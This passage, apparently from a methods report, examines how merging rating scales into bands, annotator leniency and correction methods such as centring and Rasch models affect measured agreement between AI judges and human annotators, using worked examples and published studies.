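Another weakness of S on long scales is that adding categories nobody uses raises it, because chance agreement is taken to be one divided by the number of categories. If the judge and annotator only use scores from 6 to 10, chance agreement on the ten-point scale is still 10% under this formula, although a guesser who knew how often they gave each score could match at least 20% of the time.

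### High agreement with a negative kappa

When nearly all items get the same score, kappa's reliance on category frequencies causes the opposite problem, a low kappa despite high agreement. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had two tax-law experts rate AI-written summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. For the summaries' form, the experts gave the same score on 78.6% of 28 issues and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was −0.11 with both linear and quadratic weights.

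The published averages, 4.86 and 4.93, are enough to reconstruct the ratings. The first expert gave four summaries a 4, the second gave two others a 4, and every other score was a 5. Chance agreement is therefore (24/28 × 26/28) + (4/28 × 2/28) = 80.6%. The experts agreed slightly less often than that, so kappa is negative. The weights make no difference because the experts used only two scores, one point apart.

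Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In the same study, the experts had their lowest exact agreement, 64.3%, on whether each issue was framed at the right level of generality. But linearly weighted kappa there was 0.40, because their scores varied more. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) similarly explains near-zero and negative kappas between AI judges and people on rare violations by coding agents. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between exact agreement and kappa "kappa deflation".

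Piccioli and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed to stay stable when one score dominates. It came to 0.98 for the form of the summaries, which fairly reflects how close the experts' scores were. But a judge that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would have matched the first expert on 86% of issues, more often than the second expert did, with an AC2 of 0.99 and a kappa of zero. The experts' negative kappa reflects the fact that they never picked out the same summary as weaker, though with only six scores below 5, the sample is too small to tell whether they could.

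Merging makes this situation more likely, because a broad band can contain most of the items. If the legal experts' 4s and 5s shared a band, agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined, since the formula would divide zero by zero. In the *ICLE++* essays, one band would hold 90% of the overall quality scores. A judge that used the bands in the same proportions as the annotators would have a chance agreement of about 82%, so a band accuracy of 85% would give a kappa of just under 0.2.

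## Band edges and the habits of individual annotators

Broad bands remove some of the disagreement caused by annotators' scoring habits. How much they remove depends on the kind of habit and on how many items lie close to a band edge.

### What goes into a score

A simple model breaks an annotator's score for an item into parts:

score = m + L + s(q − m) + wf + e

The annotator then rounds the result to a whole number on the scale. The item's quality as annotators in general see it is q, and m is the middle of the scale, which is 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. L is the annotator's leniency in points, and it is negative for a strict annotator. The stretch, s, is below 1 for someone who avoids extreme scores. The term f measures a feature of the item, such as its length, and w is how much more this annotator cares about that feature than other people do. The noise, e, changes from one rating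 to the next. Annotator idiosyncrasy consists of L, s and w, because they persist across ratings.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same structure to describe how an AI judge differs from people. In its model, the judge's underlying assessment of a response equals the human assessment times a slope, plus weighted features such as length or sentiment. The judge and the humans also have separate cut-offs for turning an assessment into a score.

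Some annotators score much more leniently than others. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of AI in team creative decisions, four raters scored the same submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. One person can also be strict on some criteria and not on others. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that trainers scoring recordings of an AI agent differed in severity on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether something happened, such as the video freezing. Changes from one fortnight to the next explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the trainer's identity raised the explained share to 16.2%.

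Noise is harder to detect because the same person has to rate the same item twice. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), workers rated how positive or negative 180 terms were on a nine-point scale, then rated them again minutes or days later. When a worker's two ratings differed, the average difference was 1.27 points. Some of the one-point gaps between annotators therefore come from this inconsistency rather than from lasting habits.

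### What a one-point habit costs

Suppose the consensus of many annotators puts 10 of 100 items at 3, 10 at 4, 15 at 5, 20 at 6, 25 at 7, 15 at 8 and 5 at 9. One annotator ranks the items in the same order but scores every item one point higher, so this annotator's exact agreement with the consensus is 0%.

With bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, the ten items at 3 become 4s and move into the middle band, and the 25 items at 7 become 8s and move into the top band. The other 65 items stay in their bands, so band accuracy is 65%. The table gives band accuracy, in percent, for other bands and habits. The annotator in the "avoids extremes" column has a stretch of 0.5, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 7. The last column shows a judge that gives every item a 6.

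| Bands | One point higher | One point lower | Avoids extremes | Always 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points | 0 | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| 1–3, 4–7, 8–10 | 65 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| 1–4, 5–8, 9–10 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| 1–5, 6–10 | 85 | 80 | 100 | 65 |
| 1–7, 8–10 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 80 |

A one-point upward shift puts only the items just below each edge in the wrong band, and a one-point downward shift does the same to those just above. One badly placed edge can cancel the benefit of having fewer bands. The two bands 1–7 and 8–10 do no better for the lenient annotator than the three bands 1–4, 5–8 and 9–10, because a quarter of the items are 7s. A larger shift puts more items in the wrong band. With a two-point upward shift, the bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 would also lose the 20 items at 6, and band accuracy would fall to 45%.

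Stretch, by contrast, does more harm at band edges further from the middle of the scale. An annotator who pulls every score halfway towards 5.5 never moves an item across 5.5, so an edge between 5 and 6 causes no errors. With bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, the same annotator puts all 100 items in the middle band and gets the same 70% as the judge that always answers 6, although the full-scale scores still separate the good items from the bad.

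The lenient annotator does worse against the constant judge, despite ranking every item perfectly. The judge, which gives every item a 6, scores higher in two of the four sets of bands and ties in a third. Cohen's kappa does distinguish them, since with bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 it is 0.33 for the lenient annotator and zero for the judge.

If the evaluator subtracts one point from each of the lenient annotator's scores, exact agreement rises from 0% to 100% on the full ten-point scale. This corrects the shift more directly than merging bands does.

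### Differences of opinion

Bands help much less with differences in personal criteria, the wf in the model, because two people who value different things can give very different scores. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) describes a translated passage that a professional translator scored 2 overall on a scale up to 6, while three people who were not translators gave it 6, 6 and 5. For spelling, the translator gave it 0 and the others each gave it 6. Bands wide enough to put a 2 and a 6 together would leave nothing to measure. The researchers sided with the translator because the other three had missed mistakes that the researchers considered obvious. An evaluator who dismissed the translator's minority view as a personal quirk would have made the reference score worse.

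In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), four to seven people rated how trustworthy, sociable or competent a social media post made its target seem, from −3 to +3. All the annotators gave the same score in 3% of cases. Merging the scores into low, neutral and high raised unanimous agreement to 26.9%. In 251 cases, the annotators split evenly between low and high. Differences in leniency could explain these splits by turning one person's −1 into another's +1, but it is at least as likely that the annotators read the post in opposite ways. The instructions to annotators mention a joke about Donald Trump's stubbornness, which his critics could take as a fault and his supporters as determination.

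Raters with equal average scores can still disagree about particular cases. In *PsychAgent* (2026), which presents an AI counsellor, two people and an AI model rated counselling on several criteria. The AI rater gave the same score as the first person 90.3% of the time and the second 78.7% of the time. Its average was within 0.05 points of both, so leniency can't explain the gap. The AI rater seems to have judged particular cases more like the first person did. If only the second person had been hired, the reported agreement would have been nearly 12 percentage points lower than with only the first, for the same AI ratings.

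Annotators sometimes differ very little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The intraclass correlation for their combined scores, which counts differences in leniency as disagreement, was 0.996. The paper concludes that annotator variability is unlikely to be the main reason its AI judges disagreed with people. In such a case, merging scores into coarser bands would mostly hide the judge's own errors, so it makes sense to measure how much annotators differ before using their differences as a reason to merge.

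### Reasons researchers give

Researchers who choose coarse scores tend to cite problems with the scale rather than annotators' personal habits. *VideoWeaver* (2026), on AI agents that make long videos, comes closest to citing habits. It uses yes-or-no scores "to reduce calibration ambiguity", because the boundaries between levels such as "slightly coherent" and "mostly coherent" "may be interpreted inconsistently across evaluators". In the model's terms, this is a concern about leniency and stretch. Annotators still often disagreed on the yes-or-no scores. All three gave the same answer 67% of the time, which means any two of them agreed about 78% of the time on average.

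Other reasons for using coarse bands would apply even if every annotator had the same habits. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, went from three grades to two and concluded that "partial credit introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power". The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, uses yes-or-no rubrics for some criteria because, when the developers tried to describe five levels, "the granularity was too fine" even for human experts.

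These reasons call for different responses. If nobody can tell level 3 from level 4, merging those two levels loses little, and the edge can stay wherever the descriptions are clear. If one annotator is simply lenient, every edge is affected, including the clear ones. (*VideoWeaver* and the *Salamandra Technical Report* offered raters fewer options from the start instead of merging their scores afterward.)

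Kappa usually rises with fewer categories whenever most disagreements are small, whether these come from leniency, noise or vague descriptions, so the rise doesn't show which of these is the problem. The five human raters in *The Granularity Gap* agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic (kappa 0.58), but poorly on how sycophantic it was (average kappa 0.21 on the five-point scale). They may have shared a view and used the scale differently, but noise or vague descriptions could also explain the difference.

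### Averaging annotators

The most common way to correct for an annotator's habits is to combine several people's scores. If one of four annotators scores a point too high and the other three score accurately, the average is only a quarter of a point too high, and rounding removes the error. Averaging also reduces noise.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators scored 168 images that an AI judge had also scored. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average, and the annotators differed widely in strictness. The judge's quadratically weighted kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each annotator, but 0.73 with the majority score of the four, which was higher than the kappa between any two annotators. Individual annotators were a noisier standard than the group, so checking the judge against one person made it look worse than it was.

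When an evaluator combines several annotators' scores and also sorts them into bands, the order of the two steps can change the result. Suppose the bands are 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and three annotators give an item 8, 8 and 4. The average is 6.7, which puts the item in the middle band. If the evaluator bands the scores first and then takes a majority vote, the item goes in the top band, because two of the three scores fall there. With scores of 7, 7 and 10, the average is 8, which puts the item in the top band, while the majority vote puts it in the middle one.

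Ayesh and colleagues combined the annotators' scores in two ways. When they sorted each score into low, neutral or high and then took the most common label, the 251 evenly split cases came out as neutral, although half the annotators had said low and half had said high. When they averaged the scores before sorting them, more cases came out as neutral, and the labels were less skewed towards low. A judge's band accuracy on this dataset would therefore depend partly on whether the annotators' scores were sorted or averaged first.

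Using the median instead of the average avoids most of this. If more than half the annotators put an item in one band, the median score is also in that band, so the order makes no difference. The median still doesn't resolve an even split.

### Centring each annotator's scores

Centring subtracts each annotator's average from their scores and adds back the group average. In the worked example, the consensus averages 6.05 and the lenient annotator 7.05, so centring lowers the lenient annotator's scores by one point and restores full agreement. Also dividing by the spread of each annotator's scores would correct for stretch.

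*Too Late to Prune* shows how much differences in leniency can distort a measure of agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters, was close to zero for its four raters because they differed so much in severity. Differences in leniency don't affect correlations, though, and the correlations between any two raters' scores for the teams were between 0.35 and 0.55, so the raters ranked the teams somewhat alike. The study could compare teams without correcting for leniency because every rater scored every submission, and each rater's leniency therefore raised or lowered all the teams' scores equally.

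Centring is risky when annotators score different items. Suppose the lenient annotator saw only the 45 items with a consensus of 7 or more. Their average would be 8.56, and centring on the group average of 6.05 would subtract 2.5 points instead of one. Every corrected score would be 1.5 points too low because the items' quality would be counted as leniency. Random assignment limits this error, and using shared items avoids it. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends sending part of every batch to two raters, and it treats each new version of an AI judge as a new rater whose severity needs measuring again.

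### A personal band edge for each expert

A band edge can also be set separately for each annotator. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, the 2026 study that compared experts' exact scores with their lists of above-median ideas, in effect placed each expert's edge at that expert's median. If an expert adds a point to every score or spreads the scores more widely, the same ideas remain above the median, so neither habit affects the list.

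The study collected about 3,000 scores for some 300 product ideas, on criteria such as technical validity and market size. For the four experts in materials chemistry, alpha on exact scores was −0.28 for technical validity, 0.46 for innovativeness, and between −0.02 and 0.08 for the other four criteria. The experts' average scores also varied widely, especially on customer need and market size.

Differences in leniency probably explain part of the gap between these low alphas and the experts' greater overlap on above-median ideas, but the comparison can't show how much because only alpha is corrected for chance. Recomputing alpha after centring each expert's scores would measure the effect of leniency more directly. Using each expert's own median also discards information about how many ideas they favour. An expert who thinks one idea in ten is worth pursuing and another who thinks nine in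 ten are will both seem to favour about half of them.

The study's experiment with AI judges gives better evidence that the experts really disagreed. The researchers showed one judge nine scores that the target expert had given to other ideas, and another judge nine scores from different experts. They compared each judge's above-median picks with the target expert's. The judge shown the expert's own scores did better on five of the six criteria, most clearly on technical validity (an overlap of 0.71 compared with 0.59), and slightly worse on innovativeness (0.72 compared with 0.76). Since using personal medians had already removed differences in leniency, the gains must come from something else in the examples, most likely the expert's own criteria.

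Leniency still affects the scores themselves. One idea applied a patented way of customising software to electronic medical records. The expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, and so did the judge that had seen this expert's scores. The judge that had seen other experts' scores gave it a 4. According to the study, the two judges described the idea similarly but had different thresholds for calling it innovative. Most ways of merging the five points into coarser bands would still put 2 and 4 in different bands.

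### Statistical models of rater effects

Centring treats a point as the same size everywhere on the scale, but going from 9 to 10 may take much more than going from 5 to 6. The many-facet Rasch model, long used in educational testing, avoids this assumption. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to human and AI ratings of summaries:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

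The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the score c + 1 rather than c. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τ_c the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. One extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7 at every step. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that including severity keeps one model from outranking another just because its judge was more lenient.

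The estimates can also produce a better reference score. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a paper on grading language learners' writing, calculates a "fair average" for each learner, which is the score the model predicts a rater of average severity would give.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, bring this approach to AI judges. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, and their paper follows an imaginary researcher who wants to know whether an AI judge's scores from 1 to 10 can replace her own. Their model places each response on a hidden continuous scale, which cut-points divide into the ten scores:

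P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c_j − φ))

Here c_j is the cut-point above score j, and φ is the position of the response on the hidden scale. The researcher can build φ from an overall average and effects for the grader (leniency), the AI model that wrote the response, and the question. She can also add an effect for each combination of grader and question, to capture when a grader is unusually generous about particular questions.

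In this model, as in the rule about band edges, a grader's leniency matters most for responses near an edge, but its effect shrinks gradually away from the edge because real scores contain noise. If an average grader has a 50% chance of scoring a response 7 or more, a grader who is one unit more lenient has a 73% chance. If the average grader's chance is only 5%, the same leniency raises it to about 13%.

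Dubois and colleagues use the model to find out why graders disagree. In one example, a researcher finds that alpha is below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. She fits the model and finds that humans score consistently higher than the AI judges, while the effects for particular combinations of grader and question are close to zero. She then subtracts each grader's effect and recalculates alpha from the model's predictions. It rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in leniency. If alpha had stayed low, she would have had to look for noise or differences of opinion instead.

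All the data in the paper are simulated, so the example shows that the method can recognise leniency, but not how often leniency explains disagreement in practice. The model also gives all graders the same cut-points, so it has no term for a grader who avoids extreme scores. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) discusses models that allow for such response styles and for differences in raters' consistency. It also criticises the usual assumption that a rater's severity stays the same as they score more items. Each addition to the model needs more data, and two annotators and 50 items may not support anything beyond centring.

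Researchers in the Rasch tradition don't keep adding terms until the model fits. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats a poor fit as "information about the items, the raters, or the construct". That seems sensible for annotators, because someone whose scores still don't fit after an adjustment for severity may be careless or may be judging something different, and it is worth finding out which.

Written explanations can help distinguish between judgments that received the same label. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), annotators labelled answers and explained their labels. The researchers read 20 of these annotations and wrote a rubric that deducted points for each kind of flaw, for use in a prompt that rescales the original labels. If two annotators choose "missing major" but one explains that half the information is absent and the other describes a smaller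 gap, their rescaled scores can differ. Centring and Rasch models can't separate these two cases because they use only the labels.

### Counting near misses as matches

Another remedy is to keep the full scale and accept any score within one point of the reference, which avoids having to place band edges. In the worked example, this accepts 100% of the lenient annotator's scores.

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* used this rule to build its reference scores. In that 2024 Korean study, pairs of annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. The rule doesn't resolve the roughly 17% of pairs whose scores differed by two points or more, and the researchers left those items out. The remaining items are the ones people found easiest to agree on, so judges are probably more accurate on this set than they would be on all the responses.

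The researchers traced many of the wide gaps to annotators who quickly gave several responses the same score, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on one response, possibly because they had lost concentration. Annotators also agreed most often about the worst responses and least often about the best. Simple leniency would shift scores at every level, so it doesn't seem to explain the gaps, and part of the problem was probably deciding what makes an answer excellent.

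Counting near misses as correct also makes guessing look more accurate. In the study by Ayesh and colleagues, a program that always gave the most common score was exactly right 22% to 26% of the time on the seven-point scale, depending on what it was rating, and within one point 58% to 67% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, came within one point on 52% of the sociability ratings when it had no examples to follow, compared with 67% for the program.

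### Choosing the edges

An analyst who has already seen the scores can hide most of the effect of a one-point habit by putting the band edges where there are few items. In the worked example, the lenient annotator's agreement with the consensus ranges from 55% to 100% across the 36 possible sets of three bands. The 100% comes from bands 1, 2 and 3–10, which put every item in the same band. If each band must contain at least one consensus score, 15 sets remain, and agreement ranges from 55% to 80%. The 80% comes from bands 1–3, 4 and 5–10, which an analyst would be unlikely to propose before seeing the data.

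Luck adds to the problem. Suppose an analyst tries five sets of bands on 100 items, and in the long run the judge would score 84% on each. The standard error is 3.7 points, so if the five errors were independent, the best result would average about 88%. The real inflation is smaller but still present, because all five sets use the same items and their errors tend to move together.

The simplest protection is to fix the edges before anyone compares the scores, based on the wording of the rubric or the score at which somebody will act. An edge fixed this way may not suit every judge. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), on the variety of language models' output, uses a threshold of 9 for grammar, meaning and overall quality to decide whether the judge has accepted a text, and reports 80.9% accuracy against human labels on 100 texts. A judge that perfectly distinguished good texts from bad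 but rarely gave more than 8 would reject almost all of them. Lowering the threshold for that judge would be reasonable, but a fair estimate of its accuracy would then require different texts.

If the rubric has no natural band edges, the evaluator can choose them on separate data, for example by dividing the items at random, picking the edges on one half and reporting accuracy only on the other. With 100 items, this leaves 50 for the final estimate, and at 84% accuracy the standard error rises from 3.7 points to 5.2. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers most of the lost precision, though the two halves may then have different edges.

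Band edges can suit one annotator but not others, and testing them on new items scored by the same annotator won't reveal this. Of the four sets of bands in the worked example, 1–5 and 6–10 work best for the annotator who scores a point too high, and 1–7 and 8–10 work best for the one who scores a point too low. An evaluator who wants edges that work for other annotators needs to test them on other annotators' scores.

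An evaluator can estimate an annotator's leniency as their average difference from the consensus on some items, then subtract it from their scores on other items. If those differences have a standard deviation of one point, 50 shared items are enough to estimate the leniency to within about 0.3 points at 95% confidence.

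## Measured effects of merging in studies of AI judges

In published studies of AI judges, as in the invented examples, agreement rises when researchers merge categories. Comparing a real judge with the imaginary one that copies the annotator's answer some of the time and otherwise guesses helps show how much of the rise is meaningful, because merging never changes the imaginary judge's kappa. If the real judge gains more raw agreement than the imaginary one, many of its mistakes must have been between the merged categories. In the three mergers examined most closely below, random errors would have produced more than half of the reported change.

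### From three grades to two

*ResearchRubrics*, the benchmark whose developers dropped partial credit, has 101 research prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. A judge decides whether an AI-written report satisfies, partially satisfies or does not satisfy each criterion. Nine people graded 303 responses to provide a standard for assessing the judges. The researchers reduced the three grades to two by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", without asking the judges to grade again.

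They measured agreement with macro F1. For each grade, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that grade that match the annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotator's uses that the judge also gave. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Three judge models, each tested on reports from three research agents, had macro F1 scores of 0.527 to 0.567 with three grades and 0.717 to 0.760 with two.

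The score for random guessing on balanced grades also rises, from 0.33 with three grades to 0.50 with two. The scores are the same for unbalanced grades if the guesser uses each grade as often as the annotators do. Precision and recall for a grade then both equal that grade's share of the items, and the shares of three grades average a third.

The table compares the study's judges with two hypothetical ones. The last row comes from an experiment in which a language model rewrote the criteria, adding qualifiers and examples.

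| | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Copying 32% of grades, guessing the rest | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Judges in the study, average | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Judge using AI-rewritten criteria, average | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The real judges gained 0.19, and the judge that copies or guesses would have gained 0.11. So about 60% of the improvement would have happened even if the judges' mistakes had been random. The rest suggests that the judges had particular trouble telling "partially satisfied" from "not satisfied".

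The last row shows that comparing scores across scales can be misleading. With AI-rewritten criteria and two grades, the judge scored 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. The judges' average with the original criteria and three grades was only slightly higher, at 0.55, but that is far better than guessing among three grades.

The developers' view that partial credit adds ambiguity is plausible. Merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" lowered the three agents' overall scores by 0.06 to 0.08. Since a partially satisfied criterion earns half its weight, the judges must have used the middle grade for very roughly an eighth to a sixth of the criteria by weight, yet it makes up a third of macro F1. A judge with an F1 of 0.75 on "satisfied", 0.70 on "not satisfied" and only 0.20 on "partially satisfied" would average 0.55, about what the real judges scored. However, the merger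 removes only the boundary between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". Counting "partially satisfied" as "satisfied" instead would show whether the boundary between those two grades caused as much confusion.

The evidence is mixed for the developers' other claim, that partial credit doesn't help to tell good work from bad. The three agents finished in the same order with two grades as with three, and the gap between best and worst was slightly wider with two (0.128 compared with 0.111), which supports the claim. But when the developers added short examples to the criteria, macro F1 rose by 0.025 to 0.036 with three grades and by only 0.012 to 0.028 with two, so the finer scale was at least as good at detecting that improvement.

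The merger also removes the penalty for partly committing a fault on criteria with negative weights, which describe faults such as factual errors. The developers describe the two-grade version as measuring strict compliance, but it is strict only on criteria with positive weights, where a half-met requirement earns nothing.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Merging can make a judge look steadier as well as more accurate. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 AI judges give the same answer when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. One task was to rate the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5.

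Judges sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers sent each prompt twice to measure this noise and subtracted it from the effect of rewording. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, so rewording reduced its agreement with itself by 20.6 percentage points. The researchers set aside six judges that repeated their own coherence scores less than 90% of the time, because judges with less agreement to lose can seem less sensitive to wording than they are.

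For the other 19 judges, rewording the prompt lowered consistency by an average of 18.1 points on coherence. The drop was only 5.7 points on a yes-or-no question about whether a statement was true, and smaller still on two tasks where the judge chose between two texts. A reviewer of an earlier version suspected that coherence looked worse only because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer. To check, the researchers merged scores 1–3 into "low" and 4–5 into "high" for both the repeated and the reworded prompts. This reduced the drop from 18.1 points to 7.4, or by 59%. The average reduction per judge was almost the same, at 58.6%.

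Having fewer categories could easily produce a reduction of this size. Suppose rewording sometimes makes a judge replace its score with a random one, with all five scores equally common. The new score differs from the old one 80% of the time on the full scale but falls in the other band only 48% of the time, so merging removes 40% of the changes. If the score instead moves by one point, with moves spread evenly across the four boundaries between scores, merging removes 75% of the changes, because only one boundary remains. The measured reduction of 59% lies between these two figures.

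The choice of edge probably mattered too, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a different one would have given a different reduction. If every change were a one-point move, the 41% of changes that survived would all have crossed the edge between 3 and 4. The other three edges would share the remaining 59%, or about 20% each, so using one of them instead would have removed about 80% of the changes on average, rather than 59%. More changes probably crossed the edge between 3 and 4 because 4 was the most common human score.

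The paper concludes that most of the extra sensitivity on coherence comes from the width of the scale, and this seems right. After merging, sensitivity on coherence was about 1.3 times that on the true-or-false task, down from about three times before. The paper also notes that having only two options can hide a real change. If rewording turns a confident "yes" into a doubtful one, the judge appears perfectly consistent, although the same drift on a five-point scale might change its score.

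These results don't measure accuracy. A judge that gave every summary a 4 would be completely insensitive to wording, and it would match the human score on 34.8% of the summaries. The most accurate of the 25 judges matched it on 45.2%.

Merging can raise agreement between different judges even more steeply. *PersistBench* had three judge models score 30 samples with rubrics of different lengths. With a ten-point rubric, the judges agreed exactly on 4 samples (13.3%), and on 19 (63.3%) after the scores were grouped into buckets. With an eight-point rubric, the figures were 3 and 14. The rubrics differed by one sample before grouping and five after, which is weak evidence about which is better when there are only 30 samples. Three judges choosing at random between two equally likely buckets would all agree on a quarter of the samples on average.

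### Replacing an AI annotator with a person

Merging can also change which pair of annotators seems to agree better, as Davide and Collovà (2026) found in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a study of the Italian language model Minerva-7B. They examined 25 prompts on which the model went along with a falsehood even though they could detect the true answer in its internal activations. For instance, a question might describe London in passing as the capital of France. They removed the part of the activations linked to the false word and had the model answer again. Annotators then labeled the result as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct.

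The original annotators were a person and a language model, and the researchers later replaced the model with a second person. The table gives Cohen's kappa for both pairs, first with all five labels and then with the four labels other than "corrected" merged into one.

| Annotators | Five labels | Corrected or not |
|---|---|---|
| One person and an AI model | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Two people | 0.54 | 0.68 |

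The two people agreed better than the mixed pair on five labels but worse on two. The paper gives the two people's kappa on five labels as 0.45 in one place, but 0.54 is almost certainly correct. It appears in the abstract and in two other places, and it fits the other numbers. The two people gave the same label to 68% of the 25 answers, and the final labels were 11 corrected, 5 partly corrected, 6 unchanged and 3 degraded. If both people used the labels in those proportions, chance agreement was 30.6% and kappa was 0.54. A kappa of 0.45 would require chance agreement of about 42%.

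Davide and Collovà think the AI model agreed with the person about where a correction begins but lost the finer distinctions. The labels give some support to this. Over 50 judgments, which included answers from a control experiment, the model used only three of the five labels and never assigned "degraded" or "already correct". One person used four labels and the other used all five. Avoiding two labels lowered the model's agreement on the full scale, as avoiding extreme scores does for an annotator. Merging hid this completely because both labels went into "not corrected".

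The reversal depends on very few answers. The two people agreed on 21 of 25 answers after merging, and chance agreement was about 50%. If chance agreement was similar for the mixed pair, a kappa of 0.76 means that they agreed on 22, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.68 is a difference of one answer. The rise on five labels probably reflects one or two answers, and some of it may have nothing to do with who the annotators were, because the researchers also renamed a label after the first round. Annotators had misread "no regression", which was meant to say that the answer had been right from the start.

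Merging raised the two people's raw agreement from 17 answers to 21. If a pair with the same kappa of 0.54 had disagreed only at random, merging would have raised their agreement from 17 to about 19, so random errors explain roughly half of that rise too. The study's main result didn't depend on the choice of annotator. Both rounds of annotation found 11 corrected answers, and neither found any in the control experiment, which removed a random direction from the activations.

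### Neighbouring levels and ties

Counting one-level misses as correct raises agreement by similar amounts without merging any levels. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for training models to detect unsafe images, requests and responses. They labelled each item on five levels from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and report 59.8% exact agreement and 91.7% agreement within one level.

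With five equally common levels, random guessing would give 20% exact agreement and 52% agreement within one level, an increase almost identical to the measured one. A fairer comparison is a judge that copies some labels and guesses the rest. To reach 59.8% exact agreement, it would have to copy about half the labels, and it would then be within one level 76% of the time. So about half of the measured increase would occur with random errors, and the other half occurred because the misses were concentrated on neighbouring levels.

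How much a one-level miss matters depends on what the levels mean, and most of these levels don't directly measure severity. For requests and responses, the researchers ran three existing safety models, one with three possible verdicts and two with two, which gives 12 possible combinations. They grouped these combinations into five levels by the share of unsafe items each had in two older datasets. The top and bottom levels contain only items on which all three models agreed, and the three middle levels contain those on which they disagreed. A one-level miss at either end of the scale can therefore mean correctly recognising an item as safe or unsafe but wrongly predicting whether the three models agreed on it.

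The researchers also asked people which of two items was riskier. When the items were one level apart, people chose the higher-level one 61.8% of the time, called a tie 22.4% of the time and chose the lower-level one 15.8% of the time. They chose the higher-level item 80.2% of the time when the gap was at least two levels. This gives some reason to be lenient about one-level misses, since people often couldn't see the difference either.

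Wang and colleagues also report how often people either agreed with the intended order or called a tie. For items one level apart, including ties raises the figure from 61.8% to 84.2%. Someone who called ties equally often and otherwise guessed at random would go from 38.8% to 61.2%. People beat this guesser by 23 points whether or not ties are included, so including them makes the levels look better without adding any evidence for them.

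In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark that allows ties, widening the margin that counted as a tie barely changed three-way agreement, which was 51.2%, 52.6% and 50.9% at the three margins. Unlike merging, a wider margin moves the two edges of the tie category outward without removing either. There are still three categories, so guessing is no easier, and the change creates some matches while undoing others.

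### Expert scores without bands

An evaluator can also reduce the effect of small differences by weighting each error by its size. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) does this for work on which disagreement seems inevitable. The dataset, LMCA, contains short texts that defend a position in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, along with critiques of those texts. Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including clarity, correctness and overall quality. An overall score of 0 means the critique poses no real problem for the position, 0.5 means it poses a significant one, and 1 means it refutes the position and is well made.

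The first version of the dataset had 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the critiques, and five others each rated fewer. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

The main accuracy measure uses no bands. It compares how the judge and the expert rank two critiques of the same position. If the judge reverses the expert's order, the error is the gap between the expert's two scores. If the judge ties them, the error is half the gap. Reversing critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02, while reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.1 gives an error of 0.8. Cooper and colleagues weight errors this way because mistakes about nearly equal critiques matter less and are less certain to be mistakes.

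Merging scores into bands does not automatically improve a judge's result on this measure. Every pair within a band would become a tie and add half the gap to the total error. This would lower the total only if the judge had been ordering those pairs worse than chance, and would raise it if the judge had any skill at telling similar critiques apart.

This table applies hypothetical bands, with edges at one third and two thirds, to the experts' scores for two critiques from the dataset.

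| Subject of the critique | Overall scores from four experts | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| A case for approval voting | 0.27, 0.29, 0.35, 0.35 | Low, low, medium, medium |
| A case for compulsory ethnic mixing in housing | 0.13, 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 | Low, medium, medium, high |

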